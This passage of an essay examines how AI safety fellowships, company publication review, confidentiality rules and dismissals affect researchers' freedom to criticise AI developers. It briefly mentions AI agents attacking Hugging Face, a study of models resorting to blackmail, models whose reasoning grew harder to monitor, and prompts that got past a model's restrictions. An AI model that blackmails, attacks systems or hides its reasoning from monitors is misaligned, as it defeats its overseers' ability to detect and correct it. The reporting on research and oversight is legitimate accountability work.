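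References pass a mentor's impression on to others. In MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors shortlisted 19.6 per cent of applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2 per cent of those without one. Part of the gap must reflect experience, since people with such referees have usually worked in the field. Newcomers do apply without such referees. yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, had one referee from an insurance company and another from a university project unrelated to safety. But after a fellowship, the mentor's opinion becomes one of a person's most useful assets. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Those who replied were probably the more successful alumni.

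The hope of a job can affect a fellow's choice of project even if nobody applies pressure. Suppose a fellow thinks the chance of an offer is 40 per cent after a project that the mentor loves and 25 per cent after one that questions the company's approach. The fellow then has a reason to avoid the critical project, even if those estimates are wrong and Anthropic would gladly hire its critics. A developer could weaken this incentive by publishing examples of fellows who got offers after their work embarrassed the company.

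A commenter on the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* worried that the program's mentors and selection process were producing fellows who disproportionately wanted to join the big developers. The fellows may instead have concluded that the most useful research happens there, which is reasonable because the developers have the best models. That conclusion would lead them to the same employers without any change in their values.

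Much of this also happens in universities, where doctoral students absorb their supervisors' standards, need their recommendation letters and avoid displeasing them. But those supervisors are spread across hundreds of departments with widely differing views, whereas a few AI developers supply many of the mentors for safety fellowships.

There is a good case that fellowships help keep developers honest. They admit physicists, mathematicians and security specialists whom a hiring committee might never have considered, and most of the fellows' work is public. If over 35 per cent of Anthropic's past fellows joined the company, up to 65 per cent did not, and they can take careful methods to competitors, universities and the organisations that test developers' models. They have also heard directly from Anthropic what it thinks its safety values require, so they are better placed than most outsiders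 to notice if it stops acting on those values.

Fellowships add to the number of researchers who could hold a developer to account, but some fellows will be hoping for a job at the developer and others will have learned to see the problem as it does, so they may not speak up. On balance, a fellowship is probably good for accountability if its fellows later work under people with other views, and much less so if they move from one mentor at a developer to another.

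Time to work independently would also help. The MATS Residency pays people $155,000 to $285,000 a year to pursue their own research agenda for 6 to 24 months. According to Larkin, it takes up to 30 people a year, or about one for every 70 or 80 who finish a fellowship. Most newcomers will therefore go straight from working on a mentor's agenda to working on an employer's.

### Comparing fellows with people who just missed out

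All this assumes that fellowships change people, but there is little evidence that they do. Thomas-Walters, who evaluates programmes professionally but is new to AI safety, examined 17 fellowships, including MATS and the Anthropic fellowship. None had published a comparison between its participants and similar people who didn't take part, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. Clay collected more than 600 alumni profiles for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* The profiles can show where people went, but not where they would have gone without a fellowship.

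MATS is among the more open programmes. In its alumni survey, which 46 per cent of alumni answered, 78 per cent thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without it. But 30 per cent would have taken part without a stipend, and people that determined might well have entered the field anyway. The 80 per cent of alumni who work in safety could therefore reflect how well MATS selects people more than how well it trains them. Similarly, if fellows end up sharing their mentors' values, the mentors may have chosen people who already shared them.

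Thomas-Walters proposes comparing the last applicants a programme accepted with the first ones it turned down. Their application scores are close, so they should be much alike, and any large difference in their later careers probably comes from the fellowship. It is plausible that the two groups are alike because the scores are rough. In three MATS cohorts, all the information from the applications explained 8 to 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings.

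Kidd objected to a different suggestion, that MATS should admit some applicants at random. He argued that there may be only a few years left before very powerful AI, that weaker fellows would waste the time of scarce mentors, and that the main results take 6 to 18 months to appear. He also pointed out that MATS exists mainly to get talented people into safety work sooner, whether or not they would have arrived eventually. These are fair reasons not to randomise, but they don't count against the comparison Thomas-Walters wants, which uses people MATS has already turned down and would take none of its mentors' time.

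A harder objection is that a few outstanding fellows may account for most of a programme's value, and that no rejected applicant is comparable to them. Thomas-Walters replied that these fellows are the most likely to succeed without help. That is probably true of getting a job, but less clearly true of founding an organisation, where a timely introduction to the right person might matter a great deal even to someone brilliant.

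MATS made 126 offers for summer 2026 and put 63 more people on a waiting list, which is enough to detect a large difference in outcomes between the two groups but not a small one. If 80 per cent of those with offers and 60 per cent of those on the list were working in AI safety 18 months later, the gap would be too large to put down to chance. A gap between 80 and 70 per cent could be due to chance, so programmes would have to pool their data to detect a difference of that size. Some people on the list will also have got a place later or joined another fellowship, which would make any difference harder to detect.

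The same comparison could test whether training changes values. MATS already has every applicant's ranking of AI risks from before the fellowship. It could ask both groups to rank the risks again a year later and record where each fellow's mentor worked. If fellows with mentors at one developer moved towards that developer's view of the risks, while other fellows and people on the waiting list did not, the most likely cause would be the mentors' influence. If everyone moved in the same direction, events would be the more likely cause.

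## Company review before publication

A researcher at an AI developer needs the company's permission to publish a finished paper. Managers can keep the result private even if they approved the topic and gave the researcher access to an unreleased model. Their decision on publication determines what people outside the company learn from the work.

### From draft to decision

Suppose a safety researcher finds that the company's chatbot often encourages users who describe delusions. The researcher's managers check whether the finding is correct. Lawyers look for trade secrets, private user data and anything that could help someone sue. Policy staff consider what a regulator might do with the paper, and communications staff consider how the press might report it. Somebody also has to check whether the paper would help a competitor, for example by revealing how the company trained the model. The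 order of these checks varies. The company then releases the paper, asks for changes, delays it or refuses permission.

All of these checks have a proper purpose, because users expect privacy and companies have real secrets, especially the internal designs of their models. When Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access similar to an employee's, it excluded those designs because of the risk of leaks, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

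A lawyer or press officer who approves a damaging paper may get the blame, and is unlikely to get any credit if it helps the public, so asking for one more change is safer. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review involved an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff, who looked for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look and had little to do with its quality.

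### Google in 2020

In 2020, the year Timnit Gebru left the company, Google added a round of review for research on "sensitive topics". According to Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020), researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or politics. Insurance Journal carried the same story as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020), which lists China, the oil industry, content recommendation systems and bias in Google's own services among the topics.

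Emily Bender says Google fired Gebru, while Jeff Dean says Gebru made a conditional offer to resign. Dean also says Google stopped a paper Gebru co-wrote because of its quality, and the company's treatment of other papers is evidence about whether that is true.

Reuters found at least three cases in which Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. In the summer before Gebru left, a senior manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a study on content recommendation. The manager added that this didn't mean hiding from the real challenges, so the request may only have been for balance. But a reviewer worried about quality would have asked for better evidence, and nobody seems to have asked authors to sound more negative. The three cases don't show why Google stopped Gebru's paper, but they make Dean's explanation harder to accept as the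 whole story.

### Google DeepMind since 2025

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules for publishing research. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers now needed several approvals before publishing, as *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) describes, and some papers had to wait six months. Nolan writes that this wait applied to strategically sensitive papers on generative AI.

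DeepMind also refused some papers outright. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* mentions comparisons in which Gemini, Google's main AI model, did badly, and papers with sensitive information about it. DeepMind replied at the time that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to wider research.

An embargo can protect a new technique while the company builds a product with it. Delaying a paper on the product's weaknesses for six months is much harder to justify, because customers will rely on the model during that time and the company may have replaced it by the time the paper appears.

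The scientists also complained that DeepMind held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. According to ITdaily, managers didn't want to seem hostile. Making Google look good was probably not their only aim, since publishing the research would have helped with that. Rivals both benefit from this kind of restraint because each avoids retaliation, but the public then hears less about both companies' flaws from some of the people most able to find them.

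There is no public sign that DeepMind has relaxed these rules. In August 2026, Nolan still treated them as a reason for the company's weaker appeal to researchers. That month, Demis Hassabis handed daily control of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu. In September, Google launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays by its own and outside researchers on the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. Its leaders expect contributors to disagree, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, DeepMind Launch Institute To Examine Artificial General Intelligence, Says Report*. The institute gives researchers another outlet but doesn't help those whose papers on Gemini are under embargo.

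### OpenAI and its economists

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's leaders on how ready they and the world were for AGI, left in October 2024 after six years. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that so many people reviewed the company's output from so many angles that it was hard to publish on every topic he cared about. He had helped write several versions of the publication policy and thought some limits were reasonable, but for him they had "become too much". He still recommended OpenAI as a place to work.

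A sharper dispute followed in 2025 over research on AI's economic effects. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* summarises a WIRED investigation, which reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish negative findings, such as evidence on jobs that AI might replace, and that at least two employees had left over it. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, left in September. In his farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

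OpenAI rejected the accusation. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should discuss hard subjects but also had to take responsibility for outcomes because it puts AI into the world. A spokesman, Rob Friedlander, said the economists studied possible disruption as well as benefits.

Kwon fairly describes a company's duties but doesn't explain why building solutions would require publishing less about the problem. Another concern is that OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, who is known for political damage control, according to Gizmodo. Chatterji's team had recently published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. That may well be true, and one favourable result doesn't prove bias. It would be more useful to compare the team's published results with any it had but didn't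 publish.

In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) invited research proposals from economists outside the company. It offered $25,000 for each project, $7,500 a month for a research assistant, and access to privacy-protected data on how people use its products. Its suggested questions include which jobs AI is displacing and who isn't benefiting, so the company is at least inviting answers it may not like. The economists keep control of design and analysis, but they must publish through an agreed OpenAI review process, which is meant to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context".

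People can argue fairly clearly about whether a paper breaches privacy, but "appropriate context" is vaguer. It might mean explaining a misleading statistic or surrounding bad news with good. The terms are preliminary, and the final contract will determine whether OpenAI can block a paper.

An anonymous former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the bar for claims about how good AI will be was "much, much lower" than for claims about its downsides. This is one person's impression, but even a moderate difference in standards can have a large effect.

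### What readers see

Suppose researchers at a developer complete 100 sound studies of its model, half of them favourable and half unfavourable. Reviewers clear 90 per cent of the favourable studies and 45 per cent of the unfavourable ones, so the company publishes 45 favourable studies and, on average, 22.5 unfavourable ones. Two-thirds of the published papers are then favourable, although only half of the completed studies were. Every published paper is accurate, so checking them more carefully wouldn't reveal the imbalance.

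A small bias in each reviewer has a larger effect as more approvals are required, even if nobody involved intends to suppress anything. If a paper needs four independent approvals, and each reviewer passes 97 per cent of favourable papers and 82 per cent of unfavourable ones, nearly 90 per cent of the favourable papers get through, compared with 45 per cent of the unfavourable ones.

Researchers also avoid projects that they expect reviewers to block. The table shows the effect of avoiding 20 of the 50 studies that would have turned out unfavourable. The effect depends on how well researchers can predict the reviewers' decisions.

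| | Unfavourable studies done | Unfavourable studies published | Share of unfavourable papers cleared | Favourable share of published papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 50 | 100% | 50% |
| Review, with no avoidance | 50 | 22.5 | 45% | 67% |
| Researchers avoid 20 studies that reviewers would have blocked | 30 | 22.5 | 75% | 67% |
| Researchers avoid 20 studies without knowing which ones reviewers would block | 30 | 13.5 | 45% | 77% |

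If researchers predict perfectly, readers see the same papers as before, but the company now clears 75 per cent of the unfavourable ones. It could truthfully say that it had become more open. But it has lost 20 results that, even unpublished, could have warned people inside the company and might have led it to fix something.

Researchers may also avoid sensitive work because they are directly advised to. Four Meta employees alleged in documents they gave to the US Congress that company lawyers had told researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data about children using its virtual-reality headsets, because of regulatory concerns. They also alleged that Meta deleted evidence of harm. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Meta said any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy.

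Counting published papers doesn't reveal how much research companies have withheld. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, describes a study of all 317 AI start-ups that had reached a valuation of more than a billion dollars. Over half had never led a scientific paper. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more. But the count excluded blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies put much of their research, and many employees aren't researchers. A low count could mean that reviewers blocked papers or that nobody had a reason to write them.

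### Evidence from medicine

Medicine has better evidence, because researchers can compare company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with studies funded by others. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that made this comparison. Sponsored studies reported favourable effectiveness results 27 per cent more often and reached favourable overall conclusions 34 per cent more often. They were no worse on the usual measures of quality, and were somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment.

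In the example of the 100 studies, review raises the favourable share from 50 to 67 per cent, also an increase of about a third. The numbers in the example are invented, so the match is a coincidence, but it suggests they aren't absurd. The Cochrane figures include every way a sponsor can affect results, such as comparing a drug with a weak alternative, so they don't measure how much of the increase is due to companies withholding papers.

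In 1997 David Blumenthal and colleagues published a survey that asked life scientists directly about withholding results. The 2,167 who answered, 64 per cent of those contacted, worked at the American universities with the most federal health funding. About 20 per cent had delayed publishing results by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. Patents were the most common reason, but just over a quarter of those who had delayed, or roughly one in twenty of all respondents, said that one reason was to slow the spread of undesired results. The odds of a delay were about three times as high among scientists who were commercialising their research.

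The university professors were reporting their own conduct, so the true figures may well be higher. The survey also shows that academic freedom doesn't guarantee publication, because scientists who are free to publish sometimes prefer not to. But the survey is almost thirty years old, and a correlation between commercial work and delay doesn't show that one caused the other.

It is uncertain how far this applies to AI safety. A drug company almost never benefits from evidence that its drug is dangerous, but an AI developer may benefit from evidence that its model is, because a model that could help someone hack a bank is also impressive. Transformer accuses developers of using such warnings to present themselves as the responsible people to build the technology. A frightening result can also attract investors and recruits, and support rules that smaller rivals would struggle to follow. If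 so, publication review might let through too many alarming papers.

A developer therefore has most reason to hide bad news about itself rather than about AI in general, such as evidence that its safeguards don't work, that its product harms ordinary users who could sue, or that it has broken a promise. The Anthropic fellows' blackmail result covered many companies' models, so publishing it is weaker evidence of openness than publishing a fault that only Anthropic's model had.

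Drug companies can also patent what they publish, whereas AI companies often gain little from disclosure, according to Nur Ahmed, who has studied industry's role in AI research. An AI developer may therefore withhold even favorable findings if they show how to build a better model. This would make the published record smaller but not necessarily more flattering.

### Findings that are dangerous to publish

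Some findings should stay private, at least for a while. A paper that lists prompts that defeat a model's safeguards lets every reader do the same. Anthropic limited the full version of its Mythos model to trusted partners after the model quickly discovered thousands of software vulnerabilities, according to Sherwood News. Publishing details of those vulnerabilities before anyone had fixed them would have helped attackers far more than it helped science.

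Much of the danger is in details that readers don't need. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported that certain prompts got past some of the restrictions on Fable 5, Anthropic's public version of the model. The US government barred foreign nationals from using either version, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Anthropic thought the technique was narrow and might also work on other companies' models. The public could follow that disagreement without seeing the prompts.

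Publishing can also speed up rivals. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and competitors built businesses on it without paying Google. That loss was commercial, but helping rivals can also make AI less safe. If a careful developer publishes a way to make models more capable, less careful developers will use it, leaving everyone less time to solve the remaining safety problems. This risk is probably the best reason for a company to review even papers that its safety team considers harmless, since techniques for controlling a model often make it more useful.

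Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told 许 that AI research might hasten dangerous models whether companies published it or kept it secret. A developer that withholds a powerful technique but uses it in its own next model hasn't prevented the danger, though keeping the technique from rivals protects the public if the developer is more careful than they are. Secrecy can also prevent competitors from learning how to make their models safer.

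A better test is whether the harm would come from someone using the information or merely from people knowing it. In the late 1970s, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out, Exxon's scientists accurately predicted global warming, and the company kept the predictions to itself. Nobody could have used them to speed up warming, and they threatened only the company's business.

### Separating danger from embarrassment

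A company's claim that a paper is dangerous is hard to check because checking it properly requires the dangerous information. Review rules therefore have to limit companies' use of this claim without forcing them to reveal everything.

The simplest way to limit company review is to set deadlines. A company might have 30 days to object to a draft, after which the authors could publish it. Any embargo would have an end date, and the company would have to justify extending it. Google's security researchers usually give other companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. DeepMind's six-month embargo is about twice as long, and it can apply to papers that disclose no security flaw.

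Reviewers should also give written reasons. Someone who blocks a paper as dangerous would have to state who could misuse it, how, and which passages would help them. The authors could then remove those passages and publish the rest. Communications staff could comment on the tone but couldn't refuse a paper because of it. Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought control over what outside evaluators publish, according to Stan (2026) in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. But limiting a company's grounds for objecting is workable. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI lets OpenAI ask for the removal of confidential information, but not of findings simply because they are unfavourable.

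Reviewers can learn to call a paper dangerous when their real objection is that it would embarrass the company. Researchers therefore need a way to appeal outside the company, perhaps to a small panel of scientists who have signed confidentiality agreements and are not paid by any developer. At present, an employee who loses the internal argument may have to choose between staying silent and resigning. Even resigning may not free them to speak, because some British contracts at Google DeepMind ban criticism after people leave, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

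A panel would create some risk of leaks, and developers would be very reluctant to show it a new model design. The panel could begin with papers about faults in models already on sale, because the public has the most to gain from these and they usually involve fewer secrets. If the company kept the right to overrule the panel, it should at least have to announce each time it did so.

The most useful reform for readers would be a public register of studies begun, like those for clinical trials. Researchers would enter the question and the date before they had results, and later record whether the company had published, delayed or refused the paper. In the example of the 100 studies, readers would learn that 32.5 were missing. From that alone, they could work out that the true favourable share was between 45 and 77.5 per cent, instead of simply accepting the figure of 67 per cent.

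A register would have to leave out quick experiments, which researchers may run several times in an afternoon. It could cover any study that takes more than a month of someone's time, and describe the few on sensitive subjects only vaguely. Companies could still test designs privately and register only those likely to give favorable results, a problem Bak-Coleman and colleagues raise about social media research.

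The register should therefore include the planned analysis. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that Meta had used a lenient threshold for statistical significance, a p-value below 0.1, in a study of Facebook's benefits to well-being. A joint study with academics on the 2020 US election used stricter rules. It estimated that leaving Facebook reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 per cent. The p-value was 0.015 before correction for the number of tests and 0.076 afterwards, so the researchers did not count the effect as significant. Correcting for many tests is good practice, but the corrected result would still have counted as significant under the threshold used in the well-being study.

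None of this would help with studies that researchers never propose. For those, the company would have to approve a study's question and method before the results are known, and promise to publish the results with only dangerous details removed. A researcher could then spend six months on an awkward question without worrying that the communications team would block publication. Managers could still reject the question at the start, so the register should list rejected proposals too.

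## Confidentiality, dismissal and the freedom to disagree

Publication review covers finished papers, but researchers also share what they know in drafts, messages and conversations. AI developers control these through confidentiality rules and employment contracts, and can dismiss people who break them. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. The researchers deny this, and OpenAI has not published its evidence or the details of its accusation.

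### Three safety researchers at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people can read it for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. In 2025 Korbak and Balesni led a paper arguing that developers should preserve the ability to monitor models' reasoning in this way. Their co-authors included Wang and senior figures from four developers.

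In their open letter of October 2026, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe their work at the company. Korbak investigated why the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra models had become harder to monitor. He was also the technical contact for METR when it examined the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, tested models for misaligned behaviour and tried to get developers to agree on limits for models whose reasoning nobody can read. Wang, who had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before joining OpenAI, helped run its work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing down the most advanced AI so that safety research can catch up, and 394 OpenAI employees signed the July letter in favour of it.

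Korbak and Balesni openly criticised their employer, OpenAI. Korbak wrote on X that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so, according to the blog thezvi. Balesni wrote that AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. OpenAI evidently tolerated blunt criticism for a time, which makes it less likely that anyone was dismissed over a single post, but managers may have become less patient after a difficult summer.

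### The search for a leak

A Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times republished, gives the fullest account of what happened next. Over the summer, staff at several AI companies discussed designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down less of its reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a draft urging companies to avoid these designs, and Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal by August. Balesni says he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised the two of them to talk. Meanwhile, METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the records of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

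On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra used a new technique, which made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI was looking for the source. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Some of those chats had disappearing messages turned on.

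About a week later, on 1 October, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them. They deny being the source of the article and write that it damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Greenblatt also denies giving The Information anything confidential.

### What each side says

Korbak says that OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says that in his exit call OpenAI objected that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Both men say OpenAI's leaders also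 cited the disappearing messages.

Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and, by her account, had asked the IT department to remove it nearly a year earlier. She explains in Financial Express that her phone's mail app mixed the two inboxes. She says she opened a sensitive email by mistake, told the executive within minutes and asked again for IT to remove her access.

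OpenAI's research leaders wrote on 9 October that an investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the researchers' letter. They said that the company never dismisses people for raising concerns and would stay "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. According to KJZZ, OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also described a "pattern of misconduct". A spokeswoman later told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She added that the company did not object to Wang having access to the inbox. This is puzzling because Wang remembers being told that the inbox was the reason.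 OpenAI may have objected to how she used the access, or to something else.

In their letter, Korbak and colleagues made three requests:

- OpenAI should keep its September promise to place outside safety assessors inside the company, and not use the dismissals as a pretext for ending its work with METR.
- It should preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models.
- It should keep up open discussion between its own safety researchers and outsiders, and set out clearly how staff may work with them.

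A research leader told staff that OpenAI "strongly" agreed. As Zvi points out, the company would have expressed support whether or not it meant it. OpenAI did sign agreements with four assessors in November, including METR, but according to Zvi, all three researchers consider those agreements a retreat from the September promise.

Critics find the company's account hard to believe. In the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then dismissed people for allegedly doing so. The objection holds only if the three shared what OpenAI had agreed to share. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which the company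 might have had good reason to protect even from a trusted evaluator.

The public still doesn't know what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, who received it, which policy they broke, or whether colleagues who did similar things kept their jobs. A flawed investigation is another possible explanation, besides misconduct and retaliation. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Balesni wrote that part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

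### How a university dismisses a professor

Most American employees, including those in California, work "at will", so an employer may dismiss them without giving a reason as long as its real reason isn't illegal. A tenured professor has much more protection. AAUP's *Recommended Institutional Regulations on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, a set of model rules that universities can adopt, lays out these steps:

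1. University officers talk to the professor to look for a settlement. If that fails, an elected faculty committee inquires informally and may advise on whether to proceed.
2. The president, or someone acting for the president, writes a statement of charges specific enough for the professor to answer.
3. The professor receives the written charges at least 20 days before a hearing.
4. A second elected faculty committee hears the case. Each side can reject two of its members without giving a reason, call witnesses and question the other side's. The professor may bring a lawyer, and there is a word-for-word record.
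5. The committee decides on that record alone. The university has to prove its case by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than showing that the charge is more likely true than not.
6. If the president rejects the committee's finding, the president has to explain why in writing and let the committee and the professor respond before the governing board considers the case.

The reason for dismissal must relate directly to the professor's fitness as a teacher or researcher, and a university may not use dismissal to restrain academic freedom. It may suspend the professor during the case only to prevent immediate harm, and must keep paying them. The committee can recommend a lighter penalty. The same procedure protects professors without tenure if the university wants to dismiss them before their contract ends.

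OpenAI owed its researchers none of this, but the procedure helps to show which parts of the dispute somebody could resolve.

| Question | OpenAI's public answer | The researchers' answer | What a hearing could examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Korbak break the rules when he communicated with METR? | All three broke clear policies | He followed the policies as they stood, while OpenAI was still developing them | Dated copies of the policies, his Slack messages, METR's staff |
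| Could Balesni share his proposal with Greenblatt? | Nothing specific | He had authorisation and removed the secrets | The authorisation, the document, the executives he consulted |
| What did Wang do wrong? | Nothing specific, but the access itself was not the problem | She opened one email by mistake and reported it | Mail logs, requests to IT, the executive |
| Did using Signal break a rule? | OpenAI had not approved it | Disappearing messages are normal security practice in Silicon Valley | Written rules, and how OpenAI treated other users |

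Wang's case looks the easiest to settle, because mail systems and IT departments usually keep records. Her account would be much stronger if the logs showed one email and an old request to remove the access, and OpenAI's would be much stronger if they showed repeated visits to the inbox. The policies that applied to Korbak should also be easy to find, although people could still disagree about what they meant in a situation nobody had foreseen.

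Motive is harder to establish, but a committee could check whether OpenAI applied its rules evenly. If many employees used Signal with outsiders and OpenAI dismissed only the three who were campaigning on monitoring, that would suggest retaliation. OpenAI could rebut this by showing that it had dismissed others for the same conduct, or that the three had done something much more serious.

### What a hearing could not easily air

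Some of the evidence is secret for good reason. The committee would have to know a model's design to decide whether a message revealed it. It might also need to read the executive's email, learn how OpenAI's security staff trace leaks, and hear from employees who gave information in confidence. The AAUP's rules allow a private hearing and call for both sides to avoid publicity until the case is over, which would protect some of this information.

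Choosing the committee would be more difficult. Professors who judge a colleague usually have secure jobs. OpenAI's employees already have access to many of its secrets, but the company could dismiss them too, so a committee of employees might hesitate to rule against it. Outsiders would be more independent, but OpenAI would have to trust them with information that it says its own staff mishandled. As a compromise, two or three vetted outsiders could read the secret material and tell the committee whether the messages had revealed it, without describing it.

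The disappearing messages create a different problem because they may be impossible to recover. If the company has to prove its case, missing evidence favours the researchers. That is right if they were innocent, but it would also let a real leaker escape punishment by deleting everything. A company could reduce the problem by requiring staff to keep a record of their conversations with outside assessors. It could then discipline someone for destroying the record, which is easy to prove, without guessing what the messages contained.

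OpenAI's earlier dismissals suggest why a company might prefer to say little. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling future superhuman AI, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also worked on it, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what the two had leaked. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reported that Aschenbrenner later said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also says he was really dismissed because he had taken security concerns to the board.

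That account comes from the person OpenAI dismissed, so it needs the same caution as the accounts from 2026. But thezvi notes that OpenAI had told Aschenbrenner explicitly which action it dismissed him for, and that this made the company look worse. The public can judge a specific charge, so an employer that expects a dispute has a reason to keep its charges vague, even if they are true. A right to written charges would stop employers from doing this.

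### Contracts that forbid criticism

Dismissal ends a company's everyday authority over a researcher, but some terms of the contract may still apply. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the employer, sometimes after the job ends, while a confidentiality clause protects secrets. A former employee who says only that the company takes too many risks may break a non-disparagement clause without revealing anything confidential.

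Such a clause became public at Google DeepMind in October 2026. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC on 21 October that she had resigned over Google's military work. She said in principle she could not criticise Google "for the duration of my life". On the same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had left earlier that month for a similar reason, posted the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. According to IBTimes UK, he wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for disclosures that whistleblower law protects. He says he complained about it through a formal disclosure in September and nothing changed.

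Other British staff then checked their contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984", after George Orwell's novel. According to NDTV, one employee told The Washington Post that public statements by staff are often the only way people learn about AI's harms.

On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. A spokesperson announced on 3 November that new hires' contracts no longer included the part that applies after employment ends. Google did not say whether it would also change existing contracts, which the protesting staff wanted it to do.

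The promise not to enforce the clause gives former employees some protection, since a court might well hold Google to it and a lawsuit would now be embarrassing. But an executive made the promise in an internal message, and someone who criticises Google ten years after leaving would have to rely on it when the managers may never have heard of it. If Google really means never to enforce the clause, it would lose very little by releasing everyone from it in writing.

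OpenAI faced a similar dispute in May 2024, when Vox reported that its exit documents included non-disparagement clauses that could threaten departing employees' shares. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged the problem and promised to revise the documents, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at the company, said he had given up shares so that he could criticise it. Putting shares at stake makes such a clause more powerful, because a threat to sue depends on a court's agreement, while someone who could lose shares may keep quiet without any lawsuit.

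The following month, current and former staff of several developers published an open letter asking companies not to make or enforce such agreements, and to let employees raise concerns with the board anonymously. According to Techopedia's *OpenAI Defends its Safeguards and Safety Record*, the letter also asked that staff be able to share concerns with the public without fear of dismissal or a lawsuit. Google's clause shows that at least one of the largest developers still used lifetime bans in contracts it signed that year.

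### What whistleblower law protects

Whistleblower laws override some of these contracts and limit some dismissals. The main laws relevant to AI safety researchers differ in whom they allow a worker to tell, and none covers criticism in general.

| Law | Status | What it protects | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
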